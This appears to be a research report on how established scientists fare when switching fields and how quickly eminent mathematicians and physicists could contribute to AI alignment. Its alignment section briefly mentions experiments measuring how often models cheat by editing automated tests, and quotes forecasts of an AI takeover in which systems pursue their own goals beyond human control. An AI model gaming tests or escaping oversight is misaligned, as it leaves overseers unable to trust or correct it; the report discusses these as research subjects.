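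The finding about scientific literature is encouraging because reading requires nothing from the insiders. The finding may also indicate that the inventors who read were more careful in other ways.

### A new co-author need not be an insider

Large studies of scientists usually record whether co-authors have worked together before, not whether they know the field. Zeng and Fan (2022), in *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research*, found that teams with more new partnerships wrote papers that were more original and influenced more disciplines, especially when the teams were large. But new co-authors may all be newcomers to the field, so this finding doesn't show whether working with insiders helps.

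Scientists also bring existing collaborators into new topics. Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics*, examined the same 3,420 physicists as the earlier study of frequent topic switching. On average, 63 percent of a physicist's repeat collaborators had worked with them on only one topic. When the researchers shuffled papers at random among collaborators from the same year, the figure was 45 percent, so the actual partnerships were narrower than chance would produce. When a physicist began a new topic, each existing collaborator had about an 11 percent chance of joining, or 25 percent if the two had written a paper together in the previous two years.

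The most highly cited physicists were more likely than the most prolific ones to work with a frequent collaborator on several topics, and they favored collaborators with whom they had written successful papers. Zeng and colleagues suggest that prolific physicists run large groups with a separate team for each topic, while highly cited ones choose partners who share their interests. As evidence, highly cited physicists and their partners had cited more of the same papers before they worked together.

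This finding suggests that trust and shared habits have some value, and a newcomer who relies entirely on strangers has to build them again. But it doesn't show that bringing an old partner into a new topic makes the work better, because successful scientists may simply find it easier to keep good partners. It also doesn't show that insiders are unnecessary, since the topics were all within physics and an old partner might already have known the new one.

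The pivot penalty among COVID-19 papers doesn't show whether working with insiders helps. It appeared in teams with new co-authors as well as in teams without them, but a new co-author might be a doctoral student, a statistician or another newcomer rather than an insider. Leo Szilard and Aaron Novick, for example, learned phage research together, and neither could have told the other which experiments biologists had already tried.

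Averaging the authors' pivot sizes also hides insiders, because an insider who stays on a familiar subject has a low one. If a newcomer with a pivot size of 1 works with an insider at 0.1, the paper scores

*(1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55*

and no longer counts as a large pivot. For a paper by two people to score 0.9, each of them must score at least 0.8. The papers with the largest pivots therefore come mostly from teams without an insider, and their poor record says little about what happens when a newcomer has one.

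### Programs that pay for a mentor

A few funders pay established scientists to learn a new field from an insider. The private Simons Foundation launched its Pivot Fellowship in 2022. A fellow takes a full year of leave to work in a mentor's laboratory and receives a year's salary and $10,000 for expenses, while the mentor receives $50,000 for research (Simons Foundation, *Pivot Fellowship*, 2026). Mentors also apply, and the foundation considers their suitability as well as the fellow's. Fellows may then apply for up to $1.5 million over five years. In 2025, the funding period was limited to three years, and the foundation chose eight fellows, ranging from assistant professors to the holder of an endowed chair (Simons Foundation, 2025).

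The case closest to a pure mathematician's move into an experimental science is Natasha Blitvic's. She is a probability theorist who spent a year with Roman Stocker, a microbial ecologist in Zürich. According to the Simons Foundation's *Pivot Fellow Natasha Blitvic Brings Math to Marine Microbiology* (2026), she began with measurements that Stocker's group had already helped gather for a field study of how microbes follow chemicals in seawater. She built a model that extracted more information from the measurements, and other members of the group then asked her to join their projects.

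Blitvic also helped to lead work on bacteria that feed on drifting particles. Biologists had assumed that such bacteria would be rare in the open ocean, where particles are scarce. But suppose each bacterium has a 1 percent chance of meeting a particle before it dies, and one that does leaves 150 descendants. The average number of descendants is

*0.01 × 150 = 1.5*

so the population grows even though 99 percent of its members starve. A model that gave every bacterium the same small ration of food would miss this. Stocker said it was exactly the kind of insight he had hoped for.

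Blitvic was evidently useful to the group within a year, but publication took longer. She was still writing up papers in June 2026, ten months after the fellowship ended. Another mathematician, Axel Saenz Rodriguez, derived a formula for how a magnetic field changes the frequency of waves in a thin magnetic material. The Simons Foundation (2026) reported his work from its annual meeting, where an economist mentoring a physicist acknowledged that the two had struggled with differences in culture and technical language. These are the foundation's own accounts of its fellows, and nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation or compared the fellows with rejected applicants.

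British research councils have offered "discipline-hopping" awards for more than 20 years. A computing scientist held one in 2004 (University of East Anglia, *MRC Discipline-hopping Fellowship*). A later scheme for information technology covered 80 percent of a project's cost, according to a notice reposted by Startup Networks. It was open to computing researchers who wanted to work in another discipline, but also to people who wanted to learn computing skills for use in their own field, which is not a field switch. UKRI (2023), the national research funder, lists similar awards in environmental science to universities including Strathclyde and York.

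No evaluation of the discipline-hopping schemes appears to be public. UKRI's *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (2026) covers a £65 million program, but that program funds interdisciplinary research projects rather than retraining for individuals.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offers the K25 award to scientists and engineers with quantitative training who want to do biomedical research. According to NIEHS, the NIH's environmental health institute, recipients study and do research under an experienced mentor for up to five years, much longer than the Pivot Fellowship lasts. The award is for junior faculty, so even a good evaluation of it would provide little evidence about eminent scientists.

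*Outcome Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute Career Development Awards Program* (Mason, Lei and colleagues, 2013) covers the K25 and six other awards. Applicants whose review scores fell just above or just below the funding cutoff should have been about equally promising. Among those near the cutoff, 56 percent of 293 award winners later won an NIH grant, compared with 43 percent of 293 unsuccessful applicants. Among all applicants, the figures were 59 and 36 percent. The gap was 23 percentage points overall but 13 near the cutoff, so nearly half of the overall gap probably arose because stronger applicants won the awards.

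The remaining 13 points suggest that the awards helped. But Mason and colleagues combined the K25 with awards for physicians and cancer researchers, many of whom were not changing fields. The awards also paid for both research time and mentoring, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

### The cost to the insider

Time spent teaching a newcomer is time away from the insider's own research. No study seems to have measured this cost, although the Simons Foundation's $50,000 for each mentor is an acknowledgment that it exists. Suppose a mentor has 25 hours a week for research and gives five of them to a newcomer for a year. The mentor loses a fifth of a year's research. If the partnership then raises the mentor's output by 10 percent a year, it takes

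*0.20 / 0.10 = 2 years*

to make up the loss. Marder had more than a decade of joint work with Abbott in which to do so. A mentor whose newcomer leaves after one year may never recover the time, unless the newcomer contributes as quickly as Blitvic did.

Small fields face a tighter limit. If a field has 20 insiders who can each spare four hours a week, and every newcomer needs five, the insiders can teach only

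*20 × 4 / 5 = 16 newcomers*

at once. More money would not raise this number quickly, because it takes years to train another insider. Delbrück's summer course got around the problem by teaching the basic techniques to a whole group, but a class can't give each student daily advice on which problem to choose.

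## How do selection and survivorship distort the evidence?

Historians and journalists write about scientists such as Larry Abbott because their moves went well. A physicist who spent three years on neuroscience and then went back to particle physics is much harder to find, because failures often leave no record. This gap in the record is one of four problems with the evidence on field switches. The others are that people who choose to switch differ from those who stay, that exceptional people tend to look less exceptional later whether or not they switch, and that fame often comes only after a switch has succeeded.

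### The missing failures

Suppose that 100 scientists switch fields. Sixty stop publishing, 25 raise the impact of their work by 20 percent, and 15 see it fall by 10 percent. Anyone who relies on publication records can compare before and after only for the 40 who still publish, and will find an average gain of

*(25 × 20% − 15 × 10%) / 40 = 8.75%*

If the other 60 count as total losses, the average for all 100 is

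*(25 × 20% − 15 × 10% − 60 × 100%) / 100 = −56.5%*

The second figure probably overestimates the harm from switching. Some of the 60 may have returned to their old field or done useful work in industry, and some would have stopped publishing anyway. If 30 of 100 similar scientists who stayed also stop, and the other 70 do as well as before, the stayers' average falls by 30 percent, so switching accounts for only 26.5 points of the loss. But the apparent gain still turns into an average loss for all 100 if the missing 60 lost just over 6 percent or so each. The physicists in *Become a better you* are like the 40 in this example, because the study left out most failed attempts.

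### Choice and luck

Scientists who switch fields may have been heading for success or failure before they switched. Comparing their later work with their earlier work does not fully correct for this.

Luck causes a subtler problem. A scientist usually becomes eminent through a mixture of ability and good fortune, and the good fortune is unlikely to repeat itself to the same degree. Statisticians call the resulting decline regression to the mean. In the model by Sinatra and colleagues, ability accounts for about 18 percent of the variation between papers and luck for the rest. A scientist picked out for a single paper three standard deviations above average would therefore be expected to write later papers that average only

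*3 × 0.18 ≈ 0.55 standard deviations above the mean*

Work that follows a famous paper will usually be less successful, partly because luck helped make that paper famous. If the scientist changed fields after the paper, the change would seem to have caused the whole drop. The expected drop is smaller for someone with a long record of excellent work, because averaging many papers cancels much of the luck. A scientist whose average over ten papers is three standard deviations above the mean would be expected to score about 2.1 standard deviations above it on the next ten. Borjas and Doran's comparison of Fields medalists with near-winners deals with most of this problem, because the near-winners should regress toward the mean too.

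Regression to the mean can also make switching look beneficial. Scientists whose early papers did badly through bad luck will tend to improve whether or not they switch. If they are also more likely to switch, their improvement will look like an effect of switching. *Become a better you* compares each physicist's early and late citations, so regression may explain part of the improvement it found.

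### Famous afterward

Lists of great switchers combine scientists who were eminent when they moved with those who became eminent because they moved. Suppose 1,000 unknown young physicists enter biology, each with a 1 percent chance of a major discovery, and 20 eminent ones enter, each with a 5 percent chance. On average, ten of the unknowns and one of the eminent physicists succeed. A historian who lists the 11 discoverers might conclude that eminent physicists rarely succeed, although each was five times as likely to succeed as an unknown. A careless reader might instead conclude that famous physicists do well in biology, because all 11 are famous by then. Francis Crick could be mistaken for an example of this, but he became famous only after he moved from physics to biology.

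### Evidence that is too pessimistic

Large databases may also make switching look worse than it is for someone who does it properly. Many papers far from an author's usual subject are side projects. Suppose that 100 such papers include 80 side projects with a hit rate of 2 percent and 20 papers by committed switchers with a hit rate of 7 percent. The overall hit rate is

*(80 × 2% + 20 × 7%) / 100 = 3%*

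If the same scientists' papers on familiar subjects have a hit rate of 5 percent, the data will show a penalty for switching fields, even though the committed switchers did better than they would have in their original fields. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions.

Minor co-authorship can also be mistaken for a change of field. A statistician who checks the analysis in a cancer paper may appear in a database as someone who has moved into medicine. *Become a better you* gives every co-author full credit for a paper, which could make people who change direction look more or less successful than they are, depending on whose papers they join.

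The retraction test may also be too pessimistic, because it followed people who were pushed out of a subject rather than recruited into a promising one. But employers recruit people they expect to do well, so even an excellent record among recruits would not prove that switching had improved their work.

### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

The scientists best known for failing outside their home field were already famous. Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for explaining chemical bonds, and later a Nobel Peace Prize. *Nobelists Gone Wild* (Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, 2019) traces his interest in vitamins to a kidney disease diagnosed in 1941. He recovered on a special diet with supplements and credited the supplements. By 1970 he was claiming that a gram of vitamin C a day would reduce the number of colds by 45 percent.

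Pauling then worked with Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, on treating cancer with vitamin C. They compared 100 patients with advanced cancer who had taken ten grams a day to 1,000 patients from the same hospital who had taken none, and reported that those who took the vitamin lived three to four times as long. They had not matched the groups by stage of disease or by how well patients could still function. If the patients who took the vitamin were healthier to begin with, they would have lived longer even without it. Similarly, scientists who are already doing well may continue to do well after switching fields. Double-blind trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit from the vitamin, but Pauling dismissed them and kept promoting the treatment.

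His defenders have some reasonable points. According to *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*, the US National Institutes of Health rejected all of Cameron and Pauling's applications to fund randomized trials. *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* notes that the Mayo patients swallowed the vitamin, while Cameron's treatment began with infusions, which raise its level in the blood much further. Let's Win's *Vitamin C Plus Standard Chemo Improves Overall Survival* reports that in a recent trial of 34 patients with advanced pancreatic cancer, those who received infusions along with chemotherapy lived longer. But the trial was small, and one of its investigators does not expect vitamin C to help much on its own.

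Pauling was also partly right about colds. *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* (2013), a review of placebo-controlled trials, found that regular doses shortened colds by 8 percent in adults and 14 percent in children. His main claim, that vitamin C would reduce the number of colds, did not hold in the general population.

Vitamin C is a selective example even within Pauling's career. He was already an eminent chemist when he made two major contributions to biology around 1950, long before he took up vitamin C. He helped show that sickle cell anemia comes from an abnormal protein, and he worked out one of the basic shapes of protein chains.

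### Michael Levitt's forecasts

Michael Levitt shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of chemical systems. Early in 2020 he noticed that the rise in daily COVID-19 deaths in China was slowing. In February he predicted a total of about 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths. By March 16 China had reported 80,298 cases and 3,245 deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why this Nobel laureate predicts a quicker coronavirus recovery* (2020).

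His later forecasts were much worse. In March he said he would be surprised if Israel had more than ten deaths, and it eventually had thousands. On July 25 he wrote that COVID-19 in the United States would be "done in 4 weeks" with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. After four weeks, he told UnHerd that about 5,000 more Americans than usual were still dying each week, and that he should have given a range instead of a number. He also did not expect a substantial winter wave. The official American toll later reached 1.1 million, according to Times Higher Education's *‘No regrets’ over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt* (2023), in which Levitt said that he regretted the American forecast but that many of his other predictions had been right.

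Specialists made large errors too. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) collected examples, including a model whose projection of the hospital beds needed in Tennessee soon fell from 15,500 to 1,232. John Ioannidis has also written papers with Levitt. Levitt's misses alone cannot show that outsiders do worse than insiders.

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) provides a better comparison. In April 2020, 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public estimated how many people in the country would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The official count was 75,346. The experts' median estimate was 30,000, compared with 25,000 for the quarter of the public who were best with numbers and 20,000 for the public as a whole. Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing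 the answer. The range contained the official count for 36 percent of the experts, 16 percent of the numerate group and 10 percent of the whole public. Expertise helped, especially in judging uncertainty, but only 19 of the experts were epidemiologists. Most were statisticians, modelers or clinicians, so the survey doesn't show how a gifted modeler from chemistry compares with a specialist in epidemics.

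Levitt's accuracy about China also affected who heard his later forecasts. If 200 scientists from other fields had made predictions about China, each with a 5 percent chance of coming that close, about ten would have done so. Journalists would then have called those ten and ignored the rest, and most of the ten would have done worse the next time.

### Is there a Nobel disease?

Some writers use "Nobel disease" for the supposed tendency of laureates to adopt strange beliefs. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe seven laureates in detail and list 14 more. They include laureates who firmly held, for much of their careers, an idea that nearly all experts reject and that rests mostly on anecdotes. Arthur Schawlow, who helped invent the laser, supported a discredited method of communicating with autistic people. Lilienfeld and colleagues suggest that success can make people feel all-knowing, and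 that very intelligent people may be slow to see their own biases.

They also say plainly that nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to such ideas than other scientists. Their cases establish only that brilliance does not prevent foolish beliefs. Folkvett's *Nobelprissjukan* (2020), a response in a Swedish skeptics' magazine to a shorter article by the same psychologists, counted 16 cases among just over 600 science laureates:

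*16 / 600 ≈ 2.7%*

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote it, thought this was not especially high, given how common such ideas are in society. The longer list of 21 would make it 3.5 percent. Both figures could be too low, since nobody has examined the beliefs of every laureate. But people pay far more attention to a laureate's odd opinions than to an unknown chemist's, so the list can't show that the prize, or the talent behind it, makes anyone more gullible.

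Many of these cases are also irrelevant to field switches. Pauling did years of research on vitamin C, but the physicist Ivar Giaever is on the list for publicly dismissing global warming. Hansson also quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who said that aging scientists can become administrators, do mediocre work in their old field, or enter new fields they have not mastered, often with dreadful results. This was Rees's opinion, based on long experience rather than a count of cases.

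### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's argument depends less on how often famous people go wrong. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), he uses the title phrase for cases where people competent in one field pass judgment on another in which they lack competence. He defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An outsider who lacks either the evidence or the skill has no good reason to be confident, and any right answer they reach is luck.

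Many questions require evidence or skills from several fields. What killed the dinosaurs, for example, is a question for geologists, climate scientists and paleontologists. Ballantyne concludes that researchers often trespass into other fields, sometimes without noticing, and should be less sure of their answers.

In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that the case against epistemic trespassing rests on anecdotes and conjecture, and asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. His objection is fair about how often trespassing happens and how much harm it does, because Ballantyne opens with Pauling and other conspicuous offenders and gives no error rate for outsiders or insiders. His question matters most in a young field, where specialists may claim an authority that their results don't yet justify.

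Ballantyne thinks it is often fine to investigate another field's questions, but he distinguishes this from holding confident opinions about them. Smith therefore goes too far in describing the essay as an argument that people should stay in their own fields. Ballantyne praises the philosopher Alfred Mele, who learned enough neuroscience to judge scientists' claims that free will is an illusion. A field switch done properly resembles Mele's response much more than Pauling's campaign. The danger is greatest early on, when newcomers know too little to tell how much they are missing.

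### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would list established scientists when they accept full-time work in a new field. It would match each one with a scientist of similar age, field and record who stayed, ideally someone who had applied for the same position and narrowly missed it. The records compared would cover many years, so that any decline after a lucky period would be similar in both groups. The researchers would then follow everyone for ten years, including those who gave up, went back or left science. Specialists would judge the best work without knowing which group its author belonged to.

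Such a study would need a lot of people. Suppose that 10 percent of those who stay make an important discovery within ten years, compared with 20 percent of those who switch. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, each group needs about

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196 people*

Fewer than 70 people have ever won the Fields Medal, so a study limited to medalists could detect only an enormous difference.

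### The nearest approximations

A Dutch census of university staff came close to a full list of people who had changed fields. *Switching Between Academic Disciplines in Universities in the Netherlands* (Le Pair, 1980) used government records from around 1970 that gave each person's field of study and current department. Among professors and associate professors, those who had moved to other fields came most often from physics and chemistry, including 69 trained in physics. Across all ranks, mathematicians worked in the widest range of other fields, just over 60 percent of them. Among the senior ranks, only physicists and chemists worked in at least 40 percent.

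The census doesn't rely on famous names, but it missed everyone who had left the universities and did not record how good anyone's work was. It compared people's current departments with their master's degrees, so many of the switchers had probably changed fields before they were established. Using department names to define fields also misclassified some people. A plasma physicist who did the same work in an engineering department counted as a switcher, while one who took up nuclear physics while staying in a physics department did not.

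Congress stopped construction of the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in October 1993. At the time, the laboratory employed 190 physicists with doctorates, and anyone could have listed them before they left. Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) reports that the last of them left in June 1995 and cites an estimate that about half had found work outside physics.

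Their paths varied widely. Fred Gilman, the laboratory's deputy director, took a named chair in physics at Carnegie Mellon University. Jim Dunlea struggled to make employers understand what he could do, then joined a consulting firm and worked at an investment company. George Yost taught himself a programming language and hoped to return to physics. Many of those who left physics went into business rather than another science, so few of them switched scientific fields.

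Losing the accelerator did not force everyone to move. The Harvard Crimson reported that most of the Harvard professors involved could turn to other projects, while two engineers lost their jobs. So those who had to start again were not a random sample of the people who had worked on it. Records of later careers are also poor. Symmetry found many anecdotes about where people trained in particle physics end up, but no statistics.

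Fellowships could provide better evidence, because funders know who applied and can compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. The evaluation of the National Cancer Institute's career awards made this comparison, but did not limit it to scientists switching fields. The Simons Foundation's Pivot Fellowship does support such switches, but at eight fellows a year, it would take about 25 years to have enough fellows for the comparison.

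## How quickly could eminent mathematicians and physicists contribute to AI alignment?

Nobody seems to have followed enough eminent mathematicians and physicists into alignment research to measure how long they take to become useful. Any estimate has to come from switches into other fields, adjusted for how alignment differs from them. Alignment research also includes several kinds of work, some much easier for a number theorist to enter than others.

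### What the work demands

Some alignment researchers run experiments on large AI models. For example, they might reward a model for writing programs that pass automated tests and measure how often it cheats by editing the tests. The mathematics is rarely hard, but the work requires programming, expensive computers and a sense of which results will hold in larger models. Experimental physicists have years of practice with noisy measurements, but pure mathematicians may have none.

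Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network computes internally. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. They discovered that it treated each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees, so their sum is

*270 + 150 − 360 = 60 degrees*

which is 2 o'clock. A mathematician would recognize this method at once. But nobody has found such a tidy description of most of what large models do, and researchers disagree about what would count as an explanation.

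Theorists study how networks learn, or try to define what it means for a system to have a goal or accept correction. One of their more concrete problems is to estimate the chance of a rare failure. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a tester who tries three billion random inputs has a

*1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(3,000,000,000) ≈ 95%*

chance of seeing at least one failure. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit organization headed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, has looked for ways to estimate such chances from the network's structure, without so many tests.

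The ratings in the table are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Kind of work | Distance from mathematics | Distance from physics | Reading needed | Pace | Clarity of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on large models | Large | Moderate | Months | Very fast | Easy to measure something, hard to know whether it matters |
| Interpretability | Moderate | Moderate | Months | Fast | Clear for small networks, disputed for large ones |
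| Theory of learning | Small | Small | Up to a year or more | Moderate | Fairly clear |
| Theory of agency | Small | Moderate | Months | Slow | Mostly unclear |

The theory of agency is the area closest to pure mathematics, but it has the fewest well-posed problems. A pure mathematician would probably do better to start with the theory of learning, although that may require a lot of statistics.

### The case for a quick start

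Alignment is a young field, so a newcomer has much less to read than someone entering particle physics, and nobody has decades of experience with systems like today's. Phage research was similarly young when physicists entered it in the 1940s.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most newcomers turn away from the hardest problems because they see no way to begin, whereas physicists who understand those problems tend to see "footholds" immediately. He thinks the work requires roughly the skill of a physics postdoc and doubts that anything can replace years of technical study. If he is right, eminent physicists have already completed the slowest part of the preparation.

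Wentworth bases this mostly on his impressions of people he has met, including those at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. One reviewer objected that the essay is wrong about the technical background of researchers at MATS and mainly expresses a preference for physics-style work. Wentworth also wants the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. That might keep them from following the field's fashions, but it would also separate them from the insiders who know which ideas have already failed.

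Mathematicians can also bring formal tools. *Announcing Timaeus* (2023), which introduced an AI safety research organization, proposed using singular learning theory to connect alignment with the established sciences. This theory applies algebraic geometry to systems that learn from data. The organization's founders planned to bring scientists into alignment through concrete projects, which would spare them the hard task of finding a first problem.

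### The case for a slow one

In the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues against hiring famous outsiders. He points out that they made their names in fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad ones. He doubts that they would do equally well without such feedback, or that they would know where the real difficulties in alignment lie. He adds that the people paying them could not judge their work either.

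Yudkowsky doesn't count the outsiders who tried and failed, but part of his argument is well supported. Expertise depends heavily on knowledge of a particular field, and newcomers have done best when someone else had already stated the problem clearly. His argument applies less to physicists who have already succeeded in a second field, or to mathematicians who created new subjects rather than solving famous problems.

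Weak feedback may also lead recruits to the wrong work. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves. Bob picks an easier problem, produces results and keeps his funding, whether or not the results matter. Wentworth says the field therefore fills up with people like Bob, whom he compares to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. A Fields medalist with a secure salary can work on a hard problem without results for longer than most people can, but may also find it easy to prove elegant theorems that don't help with alignment.

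In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner doubted that mathematical theory would help much. He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning, the method behind current AI, had come from experiments and rough intuition, and he expected the same of alignment. If so, mathematicians would have to do work for which their training is least useful. His description of deep learning was broadly accurate, but methods that make systems more capable may not be enough to establish that they are safe. Researchers can adjust a model until it scores well on tests, but good scores don't rule out failures that the tests never trigger.

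Even mathematicians who want to help have had trouble finding suitable problems. The University of Sydney ran a program on the mathematics of AI safety in November 2025. Its organizers wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but "lack a clear entry point". One of the program's main aims was to draw up guiding questions with AI experts.

### Daniel Murfet and Jacob Tsimerman

Daniel Murfet, one of the Sydney organizers, had made the move himself. He worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic at the University of Melbourne before turning to singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed.

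The theory concerns how many of a model's possible settings give nearly the lowest error. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *w*, and that its error is *w*². The error stays below 0.0001 when *w* is between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of 0.02. If the error is *w*⁴ instead, *w* can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In general, the range for an error below ε is proportional to

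*ε*^λ

where λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Between two solutions with the same error, the mathematics of Bayesian learning favors the one with the smaller λ. A large network has billions of adjustable numbers, and the set of its best settings can have crossings and sharp points. Algebraic geometers have studied such shapes for more than a century, so Murfet could use much of what he already knew.

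Murfet and colleagues published a paper on singular learning theory and neural networks in 2020. Murfet supervised a thesis on the same subject in 2021, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*. Planning for Timaeus began in June 2023, with a research program that Murfet had established. By October, he and several colleagues had used the theory to study how a small network from interpretability research changes in stages as it learns. In May 2024, Filan interviewed him about the program and its open problems in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

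Murfet took about three years after his first paper on neural networks to produce work directly relevant to alignment, and about five to become a full-time research director. Counting from the start of planning for Timaeus, he took only months, but he had already spent years preparing. It is still uncertain how much singular learning theory will help control the most capable models.

Jacob Tsimerman's move is too recent to provide a comparable figure. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he is on leave from the University of Toronto and wants to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI. Before joining OpenAI, he had moved away from number theory and written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone. He does not seem to have published a technical alignment result by early December 2026, but four months is too short to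 draw any conclusion, and work inside a company may remain unpublished.

### Estimated times

The ranges in the table are estimates for an eminent mathematician or physicist who works on alignment full time, alongside an experienced alignment researcher. A paper counts as useful if other alignment researchers build on it. Work counts as independent if the newcomer can choose good problems without relying on someone already in the field.

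| Stage | Estimate | Earlier findings behind it |
|---|---|---|
| First useful paper | 6 to 18 months | Fields medalists who changed fields took a median of one year to get a first result, and Natasha Blitvic was useful to a microbiology group within a year |
| Independent work | 2 to 3 years | Physicists took a median of two and a half years to write a first solid paper in biology, and Larry Abbott took about two years in neuroscience |
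| Leading a research direction | 3 to 6 years | Medalists and physicists took a median of five to six years to get their best-known or major results, and Murfet took three to five years |

These estimates describe people who succeed, because most of the earlier cases come from lists of scientists famous for switching fields. An employer should expect some recruits to do worse than every range in the table.

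The lower end of each range allows for two advantages of alignment over biology. Theorists don't have to learn laboratory techniques, and AI researchers usually post papers online without waiting for a journal. The upper end allows for time lost on a badly chosen problem. A physicist who already studies the statistics of large systems might reach the lower end in learning theory. A pure mathematician who wants to run experiments on large models would probably be near the upper end.

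None of these estimates is based on the extra eight to twelve weeks that medalists took to produce a paper in an unfamiliar field, because that figure does not measure learning time. A professor who spends only one day a week on alignment would probably take several times as long as the table suggests.

A semester at Tsimerman's institute lasts about four months, which is shorter than the lowest estimate. Most visitors would need to keep working on alignment afterward to produce a useful paper, unless they arrive with a method that suits an already identified problem.

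### How much time is there?

In November 2026 Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him explaining that in a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board.

In an interview later that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than people at almost everything. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

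He did not give yearly figures beyond that. But suppose that the chance of superintelligence stays at one in three for every year in which it has not yet arrived. The chance that it has still not arrived after *t* years is then

*(2/3)*^*t*

This is 82 percent after six months and 54 percent after 18 months, the shortest and longest estimates for producing a first useful paper. It is 44 percent after two years and 30 percent after three, the same estimates for doing independent work. It is 9 percent after six years, the longest estimate for leading a research direction.

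Other estimates leave more time. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used results from *TasteVal*, their test of how well AI models choose experiments, to adjust an existing model of AI progress. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call the calculation a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Someone who began alignment work now would have about three and a half years until mid-2030, which might be enough to start leading a research direction, but only about two until late 2028, barely enough to become independent.

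AI companies could also create more time. Christiano wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A long pause would make slow but deep contributions more valuable.

Under any of these forecasts, educating a new and more able generation would take far too long. A child who starts school in 2026 at age five would finish a doctorate in 2048 at age 27. Established scientists are the main source of additional research ability available in time, apart from students already well into their training.

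### Do AI assistants make a switch easier?

AI assistants can explain unfamiliar terms, find papers and write code at any hour, and a famous professor can ask them basic questions without embarrassment. Scientists have also moved into new fields more often since these assistants became widely available.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5 percent published in a field new to them, up from 30.4 percent in 2022. If the trend from before 2023 had continued, the 2025 figure would have been about 29 percent. The average pivot size rose from 0.223 to 0.256 among the most experienced authors but hardly changed among junior authors.

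These figures are encouraging for senior scientists, but they do not establish that AI caused the change. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much AI each author used from the style of their papers. Authors with stronger signs of AI writing were already entering new fields more often than others before 2023. The gap then widened, so AI may have reinforced an existing habit. The increase in pivot size was also small compared with a field switch. In Hill and colleagues' study of the pivot penalty, papers that took an author into a new broad field had an average pivot size of about 0.7. Publishing in a new field also does not show that the work was good.

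AI may partly replace collaborators from other fields. When authors' writing showed stronger signs of AI use, the range of subjects in their papers depended less on the range of their collaborators' fields. But a survey described in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) found that scientists' routine use of AI was most common for writing and coding, and less common for developing new methods or hypotheses.

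AI coding help could make a large difference to a mathematician. In TasteVal, the human experts described each experiment in words, and an AI model wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. A newcomer could work the same way, though those experts knew enough about machine learning to decide what to ask for.

AI assistants are much less useful for ruling out bad ideas, which is one of the main things a newcomer needs from an insider. According to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), every AI model tested was markedly worse than human scientists at this kind of negative reasoning, even one that could search the web. Suppose a newcomer has ten ideas, two of them good. An assistant that approves 90 percent of good ideas and 60 percent of bad ones will approve, on average, 1.8 good ideas and 4.8 bad ones. The share of approved ideas that are good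 is

*1.8 / (1.8 + 4.8) ≈ 27%*

If an insider then screened the ideas, approving 90 percent of the good ones but only 20 percent of the bad ones, the share of good ideas would rise from about 20 percent to 53 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a newcomer with an excellent AI assistant still needs a human partner.

Senior scientists in that study were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, which might protect them from some of the bad ones. But scientists also favored ideas that resembled their own. A newcomer with this preference might use AI mainly to find more uses for familiar methods, whether or not the new field needs them.

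### Solving problems or choosing them

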